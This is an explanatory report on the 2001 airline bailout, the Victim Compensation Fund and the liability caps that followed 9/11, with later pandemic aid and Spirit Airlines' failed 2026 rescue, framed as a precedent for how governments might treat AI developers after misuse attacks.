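# Airline bailouts, liability caps and the Victim Compensation Fund after 9/11, and whether AI companies would get the same protection

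## What the airlines faced in September 2001 and what Congress passed

On 11 September 2001 hijackers from the Islamist group al-Qaeda seized four airliners, two from American Airlines and two from United Airlines. They flew two into the World Trade Center in New York and one into the Pentagon near Washington, and the fourth crashed near Shanksville, Pennsylvania. Nearly 3,000 people died. Eleven days later President George W. Bush signed the *Air Transportation Safety and System Stabilization Act* (the Stabilization Act), which Congress had passed to rescue the airlines. It gave US airlines $5 billion in cash and access to $10 billion in loan guarantees, which are government promises to repay a lender if the borrower does not. It also limited what anyone could recover from the airlines in court and created the September 11th Victim Compensation Fund (the Fund) to pay the injured and the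 families of the dead.

The episode bears on how governments would treat frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, after a misuse attack. A misuse attack is deliberate mass harm by people who use an AI model as a tool. For example, a group could use a model to help build a biological weapon and then release the weapon. The term excludes harm that an AI system does without such people directing it. After a misuse attack, governments might protect the developer, as Congress protected the airlines, restrict it, or do both. In both the 2001 attacks and a misuse attack, outsiders choose to do the harm and use a company's product to do it, so the argument afterwards is over whether the company should have prevented it and who pays.

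### The airlines' position

The airlines' first losses came from a government order. Richard Gephardt, the House Democratic leader, recalled that about 2,200 aircraft were in the air when the government told them to land, and that clearing the sky took some two hours (*Air Transportation Safety and System Stabilization Act*, Congressional Record, 2001). US airspace stayed closed for days. In the Senate debate, Jay Rockefeller, the West Virginia Democrat who chaired the aviation subcommittee, put the cost to the industry at $300 million a day (Congressional Record, 2001).

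When flights resumed, few people boarded them. Gephardt said on 21 September that airlines were operating at about 30 percent of their pre-attack capacity. Senator Carl Levin of Michigan said Northwest Airlines was receiving more cancellations than bookings, and Rockefeller said he had been the only passenger on a Sunday night flight to Washington. An airline's costs fall slowly when it loses customers, because it still has to pay for its aircraft. Most large carriers cut their schedules by about a fifth. A newsletter account from the Eno Center for Transportation (2001) lists 20,000 layoffs each at American and United, 12,000 at Continental, 11,000 at US Airways and 10,000 at Northwest. US Airways shares lost 61 percent of their value between 10 and 20 September.

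Even before the hijackings, analysts expected the airlines to lose more than $2 billion in 2001, David Walker (2001) told senators in *Commercial Aviation*. Walker was the Comptroller General, head of the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. United had operating losses of more than $600 million in the first half of the year, while Southwest and Continental made profits. After the attacks, forecasts of the industry's losses for the year ranged from over $4 billion, according to many analysts, to over $20 billion, according to some airline officials, whose companies were asking for aid. In a speech that November, *State Of the U.S. Commercial Airline Industry* (2001), Walker concluded that the attacks had "accelerated and aggravated" a decline already under way.

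The airlines needed insurance as well as cash to keep flying. The Eno Center for Transportation reported that insurers were cancelling terrorism cover or raising its price sharply. Existing law let the government insure US carriers only on overseas flights or in a declared war. Rockefeller told the Senate that all the airlines had received notices from their insurers. Some airlines reported premium increases of 600 percent. Senator Patrick Leahy of Vermont thought every US carrier would probably stop flying the following Wednesday, 26 September, if Congress did nothing.

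### Lawsuits, and the ways to limit them

American and United could also be sued for the deaths and destruction on the ground as well as in the air. To win damages, a claimant must normally prove negligence, meaning that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, which applies only to certain activities, a defendant pays for harm it caused however careful it was. Airlines were then responsible for airport security, and contractors did much of the screening, so a family could argue that careless screening had let the hijackers aboard. According to Representative John Olver of Massachusetts in *Providing for Consideration of H.R. 2926*, in the Congressional Record (2001), federal officials told a congressional hearing the day before the vote that screeners frequently missed guns and knives.

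Liability insurance pays what a company owes to others up to the policy's limit, and the company must pay the rest from its own assets. Phil Kolczynski, an aviation lawyer who analysed the law that autumn, cited estimates of $10 billion to $15 billion in claims, against reported cover of $3.2 billion for each of the two airlines. These figures were rough, and he was still counting at least 6,000 dead, about twice the final toll, but even the low estimate exceeded the two airlines' combined cover.

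Insurers, like the victims' families, could bring claims against the airlines. An insurer that has paid a customer for a loss can usually take over the customer's right to sue whoever caused it, which lawyers call subrogation. The companies that insured property at the World Trade Center could therefore pay their customers and then try to recover the money from the airlines. The prospect of such suits was enough to hurt the airlines. Senator John McCain of Arizona said that aviation financiers had told Congress the potential liability was a barrier to lending.

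A legislature can shield a company from claims like these in several ways, with very different results for victims. Take an attack that does $10 billion of harm, and a negligent company with $3 billion of insurance:

- A *liability cap* limits the total the company can be made to pay. If the cap equals its insurance, the company owes $3 billion and the victims go without the other $7 billion, unless someone else pays it.
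- *Immunity* means that the company owes nothing for that class of harm, often on conditions. The victims recover nothing from it.
- An *indemnity* is a government promise to pay the company's liabilities, usually above a set amount. The victims can recover the full $10 billion, and taxpayers bear whatever lies above the threshold.

According to the Eno Center for Transportation, the airlines wanted the government to indemnify American and United against claims for harm on the ground. Congress instead capped their liability for the 11 September attacks at the limits of their insurance.

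### From the first bill to the signing

Congress first tried to help the airlines on Friday 14 September. Don Young of Alaska, the Republican chairman of the House transportation committee, and James Oberstar of Minnesota, its senior Democrat, brought forward a bill to provide $2.5 billion in cash and $12.5 billion in loans or guarantees. Objections on the floor stopped it that night. Its supporters had wanted to reassure investors before the stock market reopened on Monday, when most airline shares fell by roughly 40 percent.

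The airlines asked for more over the next week. On 18 September, six airline executives and the president of the Air Transport Association, the industry's trade group, discussed rescue options with the administration, according to International Information Programs, a State Department news service. That week the airlines requested $5 billion in cash, $11.2 billion in loans or guarantees, a year's ticket and cargo taxes (worth $7 billion), and relief from fuel tax. They also wanted help with insurance, protection from lawsuits and a federal takeover of airport security.

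Executives then made the case in person. The U.S. House hearing record lists witnesses from Delta, Northwest, American and Alaska Airlines, as well as union leaders. International Information Programs reported that Leo Mullin, Delta's chief executive, warned that an avalanche of lawsuits would limit the airlines' ability to raise capital and buy insurance. The World Socialist Web Site (2001), a partisan source, named Donald Carty of American's parent company and Gordon Bethune of Continental among the chief executives who lobbied Washington. It also reported that airline directors telephoned leading members of Congress, and that Continental director Kirbyjon Caldwell called three senators on 19 September.

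In a letter to Bush on 20 September, the airlines dropped their request for tax relief, after quiet lobbying against it by airports and construction firms that benefit from ticket-tax spending. They raised their loan request to $12.5 billion and kept their demands for cash and liability protection. A White House meeting that day settled the outline of a deal.

On the same day, Walker advised the Senate Commerce Committee to define the problem, choose tools that fit it, and protect the taxpayer. To define the problem, he suggested a "but for" test, asking what losses the airlines would have avoided if the attacks had not happened. He also suggested separating losses the government caused by closing the airspace from losses caused by people choosing not to fly. He said grants might suit the first kind, while loan guarantees are based on the assumption that a company will recover and repay.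 He wanted an oversight board, a plan for ending the aid, and something in return for the government's risk, such as a share in the companies. He warned that other industries were already asking for help and that whatever Congress did for aviation was likely to set a precedent.

Congress followed part of this advice. It created the Air Transportation Stabilization Board (the Stabilization Board) to decide on loan guarantees, and let the board take warrants, which are rights to buy a company's shares later at a fixed price. It excluded losses that the airlines would have suffered anyway from the cash compensation, but did not limit the cash to losses from the shutdown.

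The Senate passed the bill by 96 votes to 1 on the afternoon of 21 September. The House passed it that evening, 356 to 54, after an hour's debate under a rule that barred ordinary amendments. Opponents could make one procedural motion, and Peter DeFazio, an Oregon Democrat, used it to propose that airlines pay for laid-off employees' health insurance for 18 months and that federal employees take over passenger screening. The motion lost, 174 to 239. Bush signed the bill the next day at Camp David.

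### What the dissenters said

Peter Fitzgerald, a Republican from Illinois, where United and American both had a hub at O'Hare, cast the only vote against the bill in the Senate. He argued that the airlines' claim on public money rested on the order that had grounded them, which analysts had told the Commerce Committee cost the industry $2 billion to $3 billion. Delta had lost $70 million a day, or $210 million over three days, and stood to receive about $800 million. Fitzgerald said the bill transferred losses "from the airline industry shareholders to Joe Taxpayer". He and Senator Jon Corzine had won the language on warrants for loan guarantees, but Fitzgerald wanted the government to demand warrants for the cash too.

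Estimates of the shutdown's cost varied widely. Representative Maurice Hinchey of New York cited congressional Democratic staff who put it between $360 million and $1 billion. Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon objected that the figures behind the bill came from the industry and that nobody independent had checked them, but he voted for the bill on the promise of a GAO briefing within a week. Henry Waxman, a California Democrat, made the same complaint in his statement *Air Transportation Safety and System Stabilization Act* (2001) and added that the relevant committees had never considered the bill. By November, Walker reported that GAO had found the $5 billion total reasonable. This addressed Wyden's concern about the figures but not Fitzgerald's objection, which was to compensating the airlines for the fall in demand at all.

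Supporters answered that aviation was a special case because attackers had used its planes as weapons, the government had then halted its flights, and much of the economy depended on it. Corzine added that officers at McGuire Air Force Base had told him private airlines might provide about 40 percent of the transport needed in a full war. Not everyone outside aviation was persuaded, and within days travel agents were asking Congress for $4 billion in grants and interest-free loans, the Los Angeles Times (2001) reported.

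The loudest protest was about workers. Airlines had announced close to 100,000 layoffs, and the bill contained nothing for the people losing their jobs. Martin Frost, a Texas Democrat, said his party thought it had a bipartisan agreement to extend unemployment insurance and health coverage, but lost it late on the night before the vote. Unions pressed for that help and for limits on executive pay. The final bill did restrict pay at airlines that took loan guarantees, which prompted Jan Schakowsky of Illinois to point out that it had a whole section on executives and not a word about workers. Gephardt and the Republican Speaker, Dennis Hastert, promised to return to the subject. Many Democrats voted yes because of such promises, so members liked the bill less than the lopsided totals suggest.

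### The four titles, and how the Fund got in

The Stabilization Act has four main titles, followed by two very short ones. The fifth endorses $3 billion in security spending, and the sixth is a standard clause that keeps the rest of the law in force if a court strikes down part of it.

| Title | Subject | Main provision |
|---|---|---|
| I | Money | $5 billion in cash and up to $10 billion in loan guarantees |
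| II | Insurance | Help with higher premiums, and government cover for some losses from later attacks |
| III | Tax | More time to pay certain taxes |
| IV | Victims | The Fund, and a liability cap for the airlines |

Congress added a victims' fund to the bill late in the week, as a result of the dispute over the airlines' demand for protection from lawsuits. The airlines had not asked for a fund, but Senator Christopher Bond of Missouri had called for victims' compensation the week before. A cap on the airlines' liability alone would have left thousands of families competing with property owners and insurers for a limited sum. Senator Charles Schumer of New York described "a huge fight on the liability issue" and feared that families of people killed in the World Trade Center would fare worse than victims on the ground in earlier disasters. Gephardt told the House that negotiators had fought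 the previous night for a bill that capped the airlines' liability without capping what the families could receive.

McCain gave the fullest explanation for pairing the two measures. Courts might find the airlines negligent and award damages that could force them to sell everything they owned, or find only the terrorists at fault, which might leave the victims with nothing. The cap addressed the first risk, and the Fund addressed the second by offering no-fault compensation, which is payment without proof that anyone was to blame. Don Nickles, a Republican senator from Oklahoma, would have preferred to postpone the Fund because he thought such a complex scheme needed more study. Several leading Republicans wanted a limit on its total cost but failed to get one. The Association of Trial Lawyers of America, whose members might have brought the lawsuits, praised the plan and offered to represent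 families before the Fund for free.

Kolczynski took the less generous view that Congress had designed the Fund to shield the airlines from the victims' lawsuits. His view is compatible with McCain's, because anyone who filed a claim with the Fund gave up the right to sue over the attacks, so each family that chose the Fund meant one fewer claim against the airlines' insurance.

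## The cash grants and loan guarantees

Congress attached few conditions to the $5 billion in cash but many to the $10 billion in loan guarantees. An airline could claim cash by documenting its losses, and the first payments went out within days. To get a guarantee, it had to convince a board of senior officials that it could not borrow elsewhere and that the loan was prudent. The airlines eventually drew more than nine-tenths of the cash and less than a sixth of the guarantees.

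### How the grants worked

The Stabilization Act compensated airlines for direct losses from the government's order to stop flying, and for incremental losses, which were any others that the attacks caused between 11 September and the end of 2001. The incremental losses were mostly lost fares. Airlines had to prove both kinds of loss with sworn financial statements or similar records.

The Act also gave each airline a ceiling that depended on its size. For passenger airlines the measure of size was available seat miles, in which one seat flown one mile counts as one, whether or not anyone is sitting in it. An airline's ceiling was its share of all the seat miles flown in August 2001, multiplied by $4.5 billion. It received its proven losses or its ceiling, whichever was lower:

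payment = the lesser of (proven losses) and (share of August 2001 seat miles × $4.5 billion)

An airline with 10 percent of the seat miles could receive at most $450 million. If it lost $600 million, it received $450 million and absorbed the other $150 million. If it lost $300 million, it received $300 million, and the government kept the unused $150 million instead of giving it to other airlines. Cargo airlines shared the remaining $500 million in the same way, except that their limits were based on the tonnage of paying freight multiplied by the distance flown.

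Nothing in the calculation turned on fault. American and United, whose aircraft the hijackers had used, claimed on the same terms as everyone else.

The Department of Transportation, which ran the scheme, calculated each airline's loss by taking the airline's own forecast from before 11 September and subtracting its actual result for the rest of the year. An airline that had expected a $20 million profit and then lost $280 million therefore had a loss of $300 million. This was close to the "but for" test that Walker had recommended to the Senate, but, as GAO's *Aviation Assistance* (2004) pointed out, a more optimistic forecast produced a larger calculated loss. Two airlines of similar size could also receive different sums because one flew more on the East Coast, where more passengers stayed away.

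Airlines disputed two accounting questions with the department. The first was whether cost savings should offset an airline's losses. The department subtracted any savings an airline made after the attacks, reasoning that managers owed it to their shareholders to economise anyway. One airline had cut its spending on meals by more than the industry average and argued that the excess should not be subtracted, but the department disagreed.

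More money was at stake in a dispute over the falling value of aircraft. Airlines wanted compensation for impairment losses, the write-downs they took because their planes were now worth less than their accounts showed. The department excluded about $2 billion of these. It argued that a plane loses value because people expect it to earn less in future, and that the grants were already replacing the lost earnings. It also thought that nobody could separate the effect of the attacks on aircraft values from that of the economic slowdown that had begun earlier. The airlines replied that accounting rules recognised the write-downs as real losses and that lower asset values made it harder to borrow. Three of them took the department to a federal appeals court, where the case was still pending in June 2004.

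### Who received the cash

The department paid in three rounds so that airlines would get money before their accounts were final. They first received up to half of their estimated entitlement, then 85 percent, and the full amount once they had submitted actual results. According to GAO's *Aviation Assistance* (2003), the department had paid $2.3 billion by 30 September 2001, eight days after Bush signed the Act, and $4.6 billion by July 2003.

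Of the 448 applicants that received money, 355 recovered only part of their losses because those losses exceeded their ceilings. The 14 major carriers, those with annual revenue above $1 billion, received $4.1 billion, which was 88 percent of the total and about 73 percent of the $5.6 billion they had claimed. Eight of the 14 recovered everything the department allowed. Because the other 93 recipients had losses below their ceilings, $363 million was left over, and Congress took back $90 million of it in February 2003.

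The early payments were sometimes too large. FedEx received about $101 million in the first round. The department then decided that FedEx's losses were only $69 million and asked for $32 million back. FedEx sued, putting its losses at $119 million.

GAO found that the department had a structured process for excluding losses unrelated to the attacks. But GAO did not audit the records behind the claims, so the $5.6 billion is the airlines' own figure. GAO also found that the department did not always record the reasons for a payment decision in its files, although the reviewers could explain every decision about a major carrier when asked.

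*Aid for Airlines*, Kaye's television report for PBS in early 2002, listed the largest payments as $644 million for United, $583 million for American and $528 million for Delta. American's parent company, AMR, probably received the most in the end. AMR also owned American Eagle and had just bought Trans World Airlines, and it told its shareholders that it had received $730 million in 2001 and expected another $130 million.

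Some of the money went to unexpected recipients. CBS News' *9/11 Airline Bailout* found payments of $5 million to helicopter companies, including some that ran tours of the Grand Canyon, and nearly $10 million to a freight company that owned no aircraft. Three bankrupt airlines received $20 million between them. Senator Fitzgerald, the only senator to oppose the bill, called the programme "a massive boondoggle". Such firms received little compared with the major carriers, but the public could not check the reasoning behind the payments because the department kept the applications confidential.

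### What the airlines owed their workers

The cash came with almost no conditions, which was labour's complaint. The Secretary of Transportation could require an airline that took it to keep serving the places it had served before the attacks, but no clause prohibited layoffs. An airline whose losses exceeded the ceiling on its grant received the same sum however many staff it kept.

Philip Mattera (2001), in *The Big Bailout*, wrote that the only real concession Congress had asked of the industry was a freeze on executive pay, at a time when the chief executives of United, American and Delta averaged $3 million a year. This overstates what Congress asked, because the freeze applied only to airlines that took loan guarantees. Mattera also noted that lenders gave up nothing, whereas banks had to ease their terms when the government rescued the carmaker Chrysler two decades earlier. American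 and Northwest at first tried to use emergency clauses in their union contracts to avoid giving laid-off staff notice and severance pay, but backed down after the unions threatened to lobby against the rescue.

Unions had also failed to win help for laid-off workers. Dick Armey, the House Republican leader, had suggested that such aid was not "commensurate with the American spirit", according to Mattera.

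### The Stabilization Board and its tests

The guarantees covered most of each loan but left the bank with some of the risk. If the government guaranteed 90 percent of a $1 billion loan and the airline defaulted with nothing left to recover, taxpayers would lose $900 million and the bank would lose $100 million. Because the bank risked less, the airline could get a loan it would otherwise have been refused, or pay a lower interest rate.

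The Stabilization Board had three voting members: the chairman of the Federal Reserve, who presided, and the Secretaries of the Treasury and of Transportation. Each could send a deputy. The Comptroller General also sat on it, without a vote. To approve a guarantee the board had to find that:

- credit was not reasonably available to the airline;
- the airline was borrowing prudently;
- the deal was a necessary part of maintaining a "safe, efficient, and viable commercial aviation system".

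The first two conditions are hard to meet together, because an airline that no bank will lend to is usually a poor risk. The last concerns the whole aviation system, so even a large airline that was hurt by the attacks and close to collapse could fail it if rivals could carry its passengers. A similar question would arise about a frontier AI developer whose customers could switch to a competitor's model.

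The Act also told the board to make sure, as far as it could, that airlines paid the government for the risk it took. Payment could include warrants, which would gain value if an airline recovered and its shares rose.

Airlines had to accept the pay limit too. Until 11 September 2003, anyone who had earned more than $300,000 in 2000 could not earn more in any 12 months than they had in 2000, or receive severance of more than twice their 2000 pay. Employees on existing union contracts were exempt.

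### America West

America West, the eighth-largest US airline, was the first to apply, in November 2001. It was losing $5 million a day. Kaye reported that its shares had traded just above $10 for most of the year and fell below $1.50 after the attacks. Douglas Parker, its chief executive, said it "most certainly would have filed bankruptcy" without help.

America West wanted the government to guarantee $379.55 million of a $445 million financing. Citibank would lead the lending but risk only $4.45 million of its own money, because it had arranged guarantees, including some from aircraft lessors and a manufacturer. In return, America West offered the government warrants worth 5.3 percent of its shares. In a letter printed in the U.S. Treasury Department's *Air Transportation Stabilization Board Conditionally Approves Application by America West* (2001), the board called the compensation far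 too low and demanded warrants for 33 percent. It also required the airline to secure about $600 million in concessions from its business partners and other stakeholders, and to hold down its labour costs.

The board voted 2 to 1 on 28 December. Peter Fisher, the Treasury's representative, dissented. He said the application failed the Act's tests even with the extra compensation and would set a harmful precedent. The other members conceded there was "a significant risk of default" but said Congress had created the board to help airlines that private lenders would not.

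America West had little room to bargain because it had $72 million in debt payments due on 2 January. Aviation Strategy's *America West loan approved, government safety net in place* (2002) reports that the final terms gave the government warrants for 18.75 million shares at $3 each, good for ten years. Transaction fees almost doubled, to $175 million. For seven years, the airline would have to repay part of the loan early if its unit labour costs rose above the plan it gave the board. Its workers, already among the lowest paid in the industry, feared that managers would use this clause to refuse them raises.

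Even on these terms, the government expected to lose money. US agencies must budget for the expected cost of a guarantee when they sign it, and the estimate here was $172 million, about 45 cents per dollar guaranteed. GAO's *Apportionment of Budget Authority for America West Airlines* (2002) found that the board and the White House budget office had broken federal spending law by committing that sum four months before the President formally made it available. The President's request to Congress in May 2002 corrected the violation.

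### US Airways and United

The largest guarantee went to US Airways, which depended heavily on Washington's Reagan airport, which the government had kept closed longer than others. The board conditionally approved $900 million in July 2002. US Airways could not win the required concessions from its creditors, suppliers and unions fast enough, and in August it filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a company keep operating while it renegotiates its debts. The board kept its offer open, and the loan closed in March 2003. The board later voted 2 to 1 to relax the terms. The Treasury Department objected in its *Treasury Statement on The Air Transportation Stabilization Board Action Today* that the changes gave up taxpayer protections that US Airways had already accepted.

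The board refused United a loan guarantee three times. United first sought $1.8 billion, and filed for bankruptcy within days of the refusal in December 2002. In June 2004 the board turned down a request for $1.6 billion. United lowered it to $1.1 billion and offered to raise about $500 million itself, but the board unanimously refused again in less than a week and said it would consider no more requests. By then, according to the Los Angeles Times' *United Airlines Is Rejected Again for Loan Guarantee*, United had cut its annual costs by about $5 billion, including more than $2 billion from employees.

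The board said that helping United was not necessary to the aviation system, and thought credit markets had improved enough for United to manage without a guarantee. The machinists' union saw the decision as part of a campaign to push down wages across the industry. Continental, a competitor, applauded it, and others argued that many of United's problems predated the attacks and were its own doing.

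### The final count

The log in the U.S. Treasury Department's *Air Transportation Stabilization Board* lists 16 applicants. The board approved seven, at least conditionally, and refused nine. One of the seven, Evergreen International Airlines, never closed a loan. The other six received guarantees totalling about $1.56 billion of the $10 billion available.

| Airline | Loan closed | Guarantee | Outcome |
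|---|---|---|---|
| America West | January 2002 | $380 million | Investors bought the loan in 2005 |
| American Trans Air (ATA) | November 2002 | $148.5 million | Airline went bankrupt and the board paid the lenders |
| Aloha | December 2002 | $40.5 million | Repaid April 2005 |
| Frontier | February 2003 | $63 million | Repaid December 2003 |
| US Airways | March 2003 | $900 million | Investors bought the loan in 2005 |
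| World Airways | December 2003 | $27 million | Repaid |

The government profited most from America West. The airline merged with US Airways in 2005, and the government's warrants became rights to 7.7 million shares in the merged company at $7.27 each. The shares were soon trading at about $22. AviationPros, a trade news site, reported that the company paid $116 million to buy the warrants back. The government's warrants in the old US Airways had become worthless when that airline went bankrupt again.

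By February 2006 the board was forecasting a profit of about $300 million for the year, according to AviationPros' *Federal Bail Out Helps Airlines Post Profits* (2006). It had already collected $180 million in interest and fees when investors took over the US Airways and America West loans the previous October, but it could not be reached to say whether the forecast included those receipts. The last guarantee ended when World Airways repaid its loan, but ATA still owed the board $86 million then, according to the U.S. Treasury Department's *World Airways Repays ATSB Guaranteed Loan*. The $300 million forecast should therefore not be taken as the programme's final result.

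### Whether the terms were too harsh

America West is the best evidence that hard bargaining protected taxpayers. The airline first offered 3.4 million warrants, which at the same exercise price would have fetched about $21 million, rather than the $116 million the board received. But the board had expected the guarantee to cost $172 million, and it made a profit because the airline recovered and found a merger partner. The board also demanded warrants from US Airways and got nothing for them. The board's caution about which airlines to back probably saved more than its warrants did, though the airlines it rejected might also have repaid their loans.

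Other critics made the opposite complaint, that the terms kept help from airlines that needed it. Aviation Strategy wrote in January 2002 that no self-respecting airline would now apply unless desperate, and reported that nearly all the other major carriers were now more determined to avoid the programme, even if they had to borrow privately at higher rates. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argued that the board behaved like a bank when its task was to rebuild a national transport system. Duane Woerth, president of the Air Line Pilots Association, complained that the board had withheld 84 percent of the money. He called the forecast profit "an insult to every airline employee" who had given up pay or lost a pension.

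What happened to the rejected airlines only partly supports this complaint, because a refusal rarely put an airline out of business. National Airlines stopped flying in November 2002, less than three months after its refusal, but it had already been in bankruptcy for two years. Spirit Airlines, refused on the same day, flew for almost another 24 years. United left bankruptcy in February 2006 without a guarantee, as the board had said it could. An approved guarantee did not keep US Airways out of bankruptcy. United's employees paid for much of its recovery through lower wages, so Woerth had a stronger case about who bore the cost than about whether the airlines could survive.

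### What the aid did for the industry

The cash grants probably did more than the loan guarantees to prevent a wave of bankruptcies in 2001. Darryl Jenkins, who directed the aviation institute at George Washington University, told Kaye that three or four of the ten largest airlines would otherwise have filed for bankruptcy by Christmas. This is plausible, because Warwick and Rayko found that only Continental, Northwest and Southwest reported a net profit for the third quarter of 2001, and that only Southwest would have done so without the grants.

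The economist Margaret Blair, in *The Economics of Post-September 11 Financial Aid to Airlines*, likewise concluded that the grants stopped a cash crisis from turning into a rash of failures. But she thought they only postponed the need to restructure for airlines that were already weak. The industry lost $7.5 billion in 2001 even after counting the grants, and analysts expected it to lose another $8 billion in 2002. Conclusions about the grants' effects are informed judgements, because no comparable group of airlines went without them.

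Blair also asked whether the aid made economic sense. Losses normally tell an industry to shrink, and most economists would leave it to do so. She saw several possible reasons to make an exception:

- Airports and air traffic control cost much the same however many people fly, so a sudden drop in traffic wastes them.
- Each route into a hub airport makes the other routes there more useful, including those of competing airlines, so one airline's failure can hurt the rest.
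- People value being able to fly at short notice even if they rarely do, and no airline can charge them for that.

None of these is a clear argument for paying individual airlines. Wasted airports are a reason to encourage travel, for example by suspending ticket taxes. When one airline leaves a hub, another may expand to replace it, and a subsidised hub airline might use the money to undercut a smaller rival and drive it out of business. The value of being able to fly depends on the network surviving, whoever runs it. Blair did think that Congress's quick action might have reassured travellers. She also noted that everyone expected the airlines' customers to return, unlike those of a declining industry such as steel, so it might be wasteful to dismantle airlines the country would soon need again.

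Earlier US rescues, such as Lockheed, the aircraft maker, in 1971 and Chrysler in 1979, had mostly helped single companies already in trouble. In 2001 Congress offered support to a whole industry before most of it had failed, which Blair considered unusual. Robert Reich's study of past rescues had found that the rescued companies still shrank substantially, much as they might have in bankruptcy.

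### The pandemic aid of 2020 and 2021

When the Covid-19 pandemic emptied aircraft in 2020, Congress focused its airline rescue on workers. The main scheme, the Payroll Support Program, gave airlines money that they could spend only on wages and benefits. According to the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, airlines also could not furlough staff involuntarily or cut their pay, and had to keep a minimum level of service on existing routes. They had to limit executive pay and stop paying dividends and buying back their shares.

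The amounts were much larger than those of 2001. The Peter G. Peterson Foundation's *Breaking Down the $48 Billion of Airline Industry Payroll Support* (2020) puts the first two rounds of payroll support at $48 billion, of which $40 billion was for passenger airlines. In the second round, an employer could receive up to the amount it had paid its employees between October 2019 and March 2020, and in return had to avoid layoffs until the end of March 2021. Aid was thus based on payroll, whereas in 2001 it had been based on seat miles and proven losses.

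ch-aviation (2020) reported that American was due up to $5.8 billion in the first round, Delta $5.4 billion and United $5 billion. Airlines receiving more than $100 million got 70 percent as a grant and had to repay the rest. Across all the rounds, airlines had to repay $14 billion out of $54 billion (Shepardson, *US Treasury receives $556.7 million from auction of airline warrants*). The remaining $40 billion was eight times the cash that Congress had offered in 2001, without adjusting for inflation.

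The government again took warrants, this time in 11 major airlines, and sold them in 2024 for $556.7 million, about 1 percent of the aid. In *The Treasury's Assistance to the Airline Industry and National Security Businesses* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates costs for Congress, put the cost of the later rounds alone at $28 billion. By April 2026, more than half of the airlines' notes to the Treasury were still not paid off. Semafor contrasted this with the 2008 rescue of Wall Street, on which taxpayers made billions. Mitchell Silk, a former Treasury official who worked on the airline programme, defended it, saying all the airlines would otherwise have folded.

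Congress also authorised up to $46 billion in pandemic loans for airlines and businesses important to national security. As with the 2001 guarantees, companies used little of it, less than $3 billion. These loans also carried conditions, including warrants from publicly traded borrowers and a ban on dividends until a year after repayment.

### Spirit Airlines in 2026

Spirit, the low-cost airline that the Stabilization Board refused in 2002, asked for federal help again in 2026. It had filed for bankruptcy twice since late 2024 and lost $2.76 billion in 2025. In March 2026 it agreed on a restructuring plan with its bondholders, but war involving Iran then raised jet fuel prices and made the plan unworkable.

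By 22 April the Trump administration was close to a deal to lend Spirit up to $500 million in exchange for warrants, according to Gioino's *Trump administration reportedly nears $500 million rescue deal for Spirit Airlines* (2026). The government wanted much more in return than it had from America West, with a proposed stake of 90 percent (The Washington Times, 2026). Bloomberg's *Some Spirit Lenders Balk as US Rescue Talks Hit Impasse* (2026) reported that a group of lenders, including the investment firm Citadel, resisted because the terms would probably have wiped out much of what Spirit owed them. The group made a counterproposal but received no answer.

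President Trump announced a "final proposal" on 1 May, and Spirit grounded its fleet the next day. The shutdown affected about 15,000 staff. Bloomberg (2026) reported that other low-cost airlines had also asked the government for help with fuel costs. Spirit would have been hard to describe as necessary to the aviation system. Aviation Week's *Spirit Airlines Shuts Down After Rescue Talks Collapse* (2026) reported that it had competitors on all but about 15 of the 113 routes it was still flying. Within hours of the shutdown, rivals were offering stranded passengers capped fares and inviting Spirit's staff to apply for jobs.

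## The cap on airline liability and the lawsuits that followed

The liability cap takes up a few lines of section 408 of the Stabilization Act, but it shaped 16 years of lawsuits. Most news coverage treated the Act as a $15 billion rescue. A 2001 commentary on the legal site FindLaw argued that the Act was also one of the largest changes the federal government had ever imposed on state tort law, which covers compensation for wrongful harm.

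### How section 408 worked

After an ordinary air disaster, claimants can sue in several courts under several states' laws. The U.S. Congress replaced this with a single federal right to sue over the hijackings and crashes, and ruled out every other claim for damages. It sent all the cases to the federal district court in Manhattan, where Judge Alvin Hellerstein presided throughout. He had to decide questions of fault under the law of the state where each plane crashed (New York, Virginia or Pennsylvania), unless that law conflicted with federal law. Congress also limited what each airline could owe on all claims together to the liability insurance it held, but gave no protection to anyone who had knowingly joined the plot.

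The suits otherwise resembled ordinary negligence cases. The Congressional Research Service's *The September 11th Victim Compensation Fund of 2001* (2002) suggests that Congress created a federal claim because federal courts might otherwise have lacked the constitutional power to hear state-law disputes between parties from the same state. Claimants still had to prove carelessness, which was harder than after a normal crash. Juries can often infer that an airline was careless from the crash itself, because the airline controlled the plane. Hijackers controlled these planes, so claimants had to find an earlier fault, such as letting the hijackers aboard.

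Congress capped the airlines' liability at the limit of their insurance, so they would pay no damages from their own funds. Claimants also could not recover punitive damages, which courts award to punish a defendant. According to Barry and Kwarta (2020), in *The September 11, 2001 Terrorist Attack and Litigation Aftermath*, Hellerstein reasoned in a 2007 ruling that New York law does not let insurers pay punitive damages, and that the Act let claimants collect only insurance money. Barry represented American Airlines in the litigation, so this history gives the defence's view.

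Congress gave the government the right of subrogation for whatever the Fund paid, so it could have sued the airlines to recover the money, but the liability cap applied to its claims too. The government is not among the plaintiffs that Barry and Kwarta list.

Congress did not decide how claimants should divide the insurance if there was too little for everyone. Each payment would reduce what remained for the next claimant, and the Congressional Research Service warned of a "race to the courthouse". Families who chose the Fund gave up their right to sue and so did not compete for the insurance money, but property owners and their insurers could not use the Fund.

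### Who else came under the cap

The Stabilization Act capped only airlines' liability, which left other companies exposed. These included the developer Larry Silverstein's companies, which had leased the World Trade Center less than two months before the attacks. In October, Insurance Journal (2001) reported that Silverstein had about $1 billion of insurance against lawsuits and wanted the federal government to protect him from paying more.

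He got his wish within weeks, when Bush signed the *Aviation and Transportation Security Act* (the Security Act) on 19 November. The act put the government in charge of screening passengers. It also extended the liability cap to aircraft manufacturers, airport owners and operators, and anyone with a property interest in the World Trade Center. New York City got a different limit, the greater of its insurance or $350 million. Hellerstein noted in a related case, *In Re* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2011), that the city had only $77 million of insurance, so a cap like the airlines' would have left much less for people suing the city.

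Congress expressly excluded from the liability cap the private security companies that had screened passengers for the airlines. A year later, Section 890 of the *Homeland Security Act* of 2002 repealed the exclusion and redefined "air carrier" to include security companies and their affiliates. Families had already sued some of these companies by then. The change mattered most for Huntleigh, which had screened the passengers on United Flight 175 in Boston. Its insurers eventually paid the full amount of their coverage, and claimants could then recover nothing more from the company.

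Each defendant had its own insurance, so claimants had a reason to sue as many companies as they could. They eventually sued more than 30.

### Whether the airlines could have foreseen the attacks

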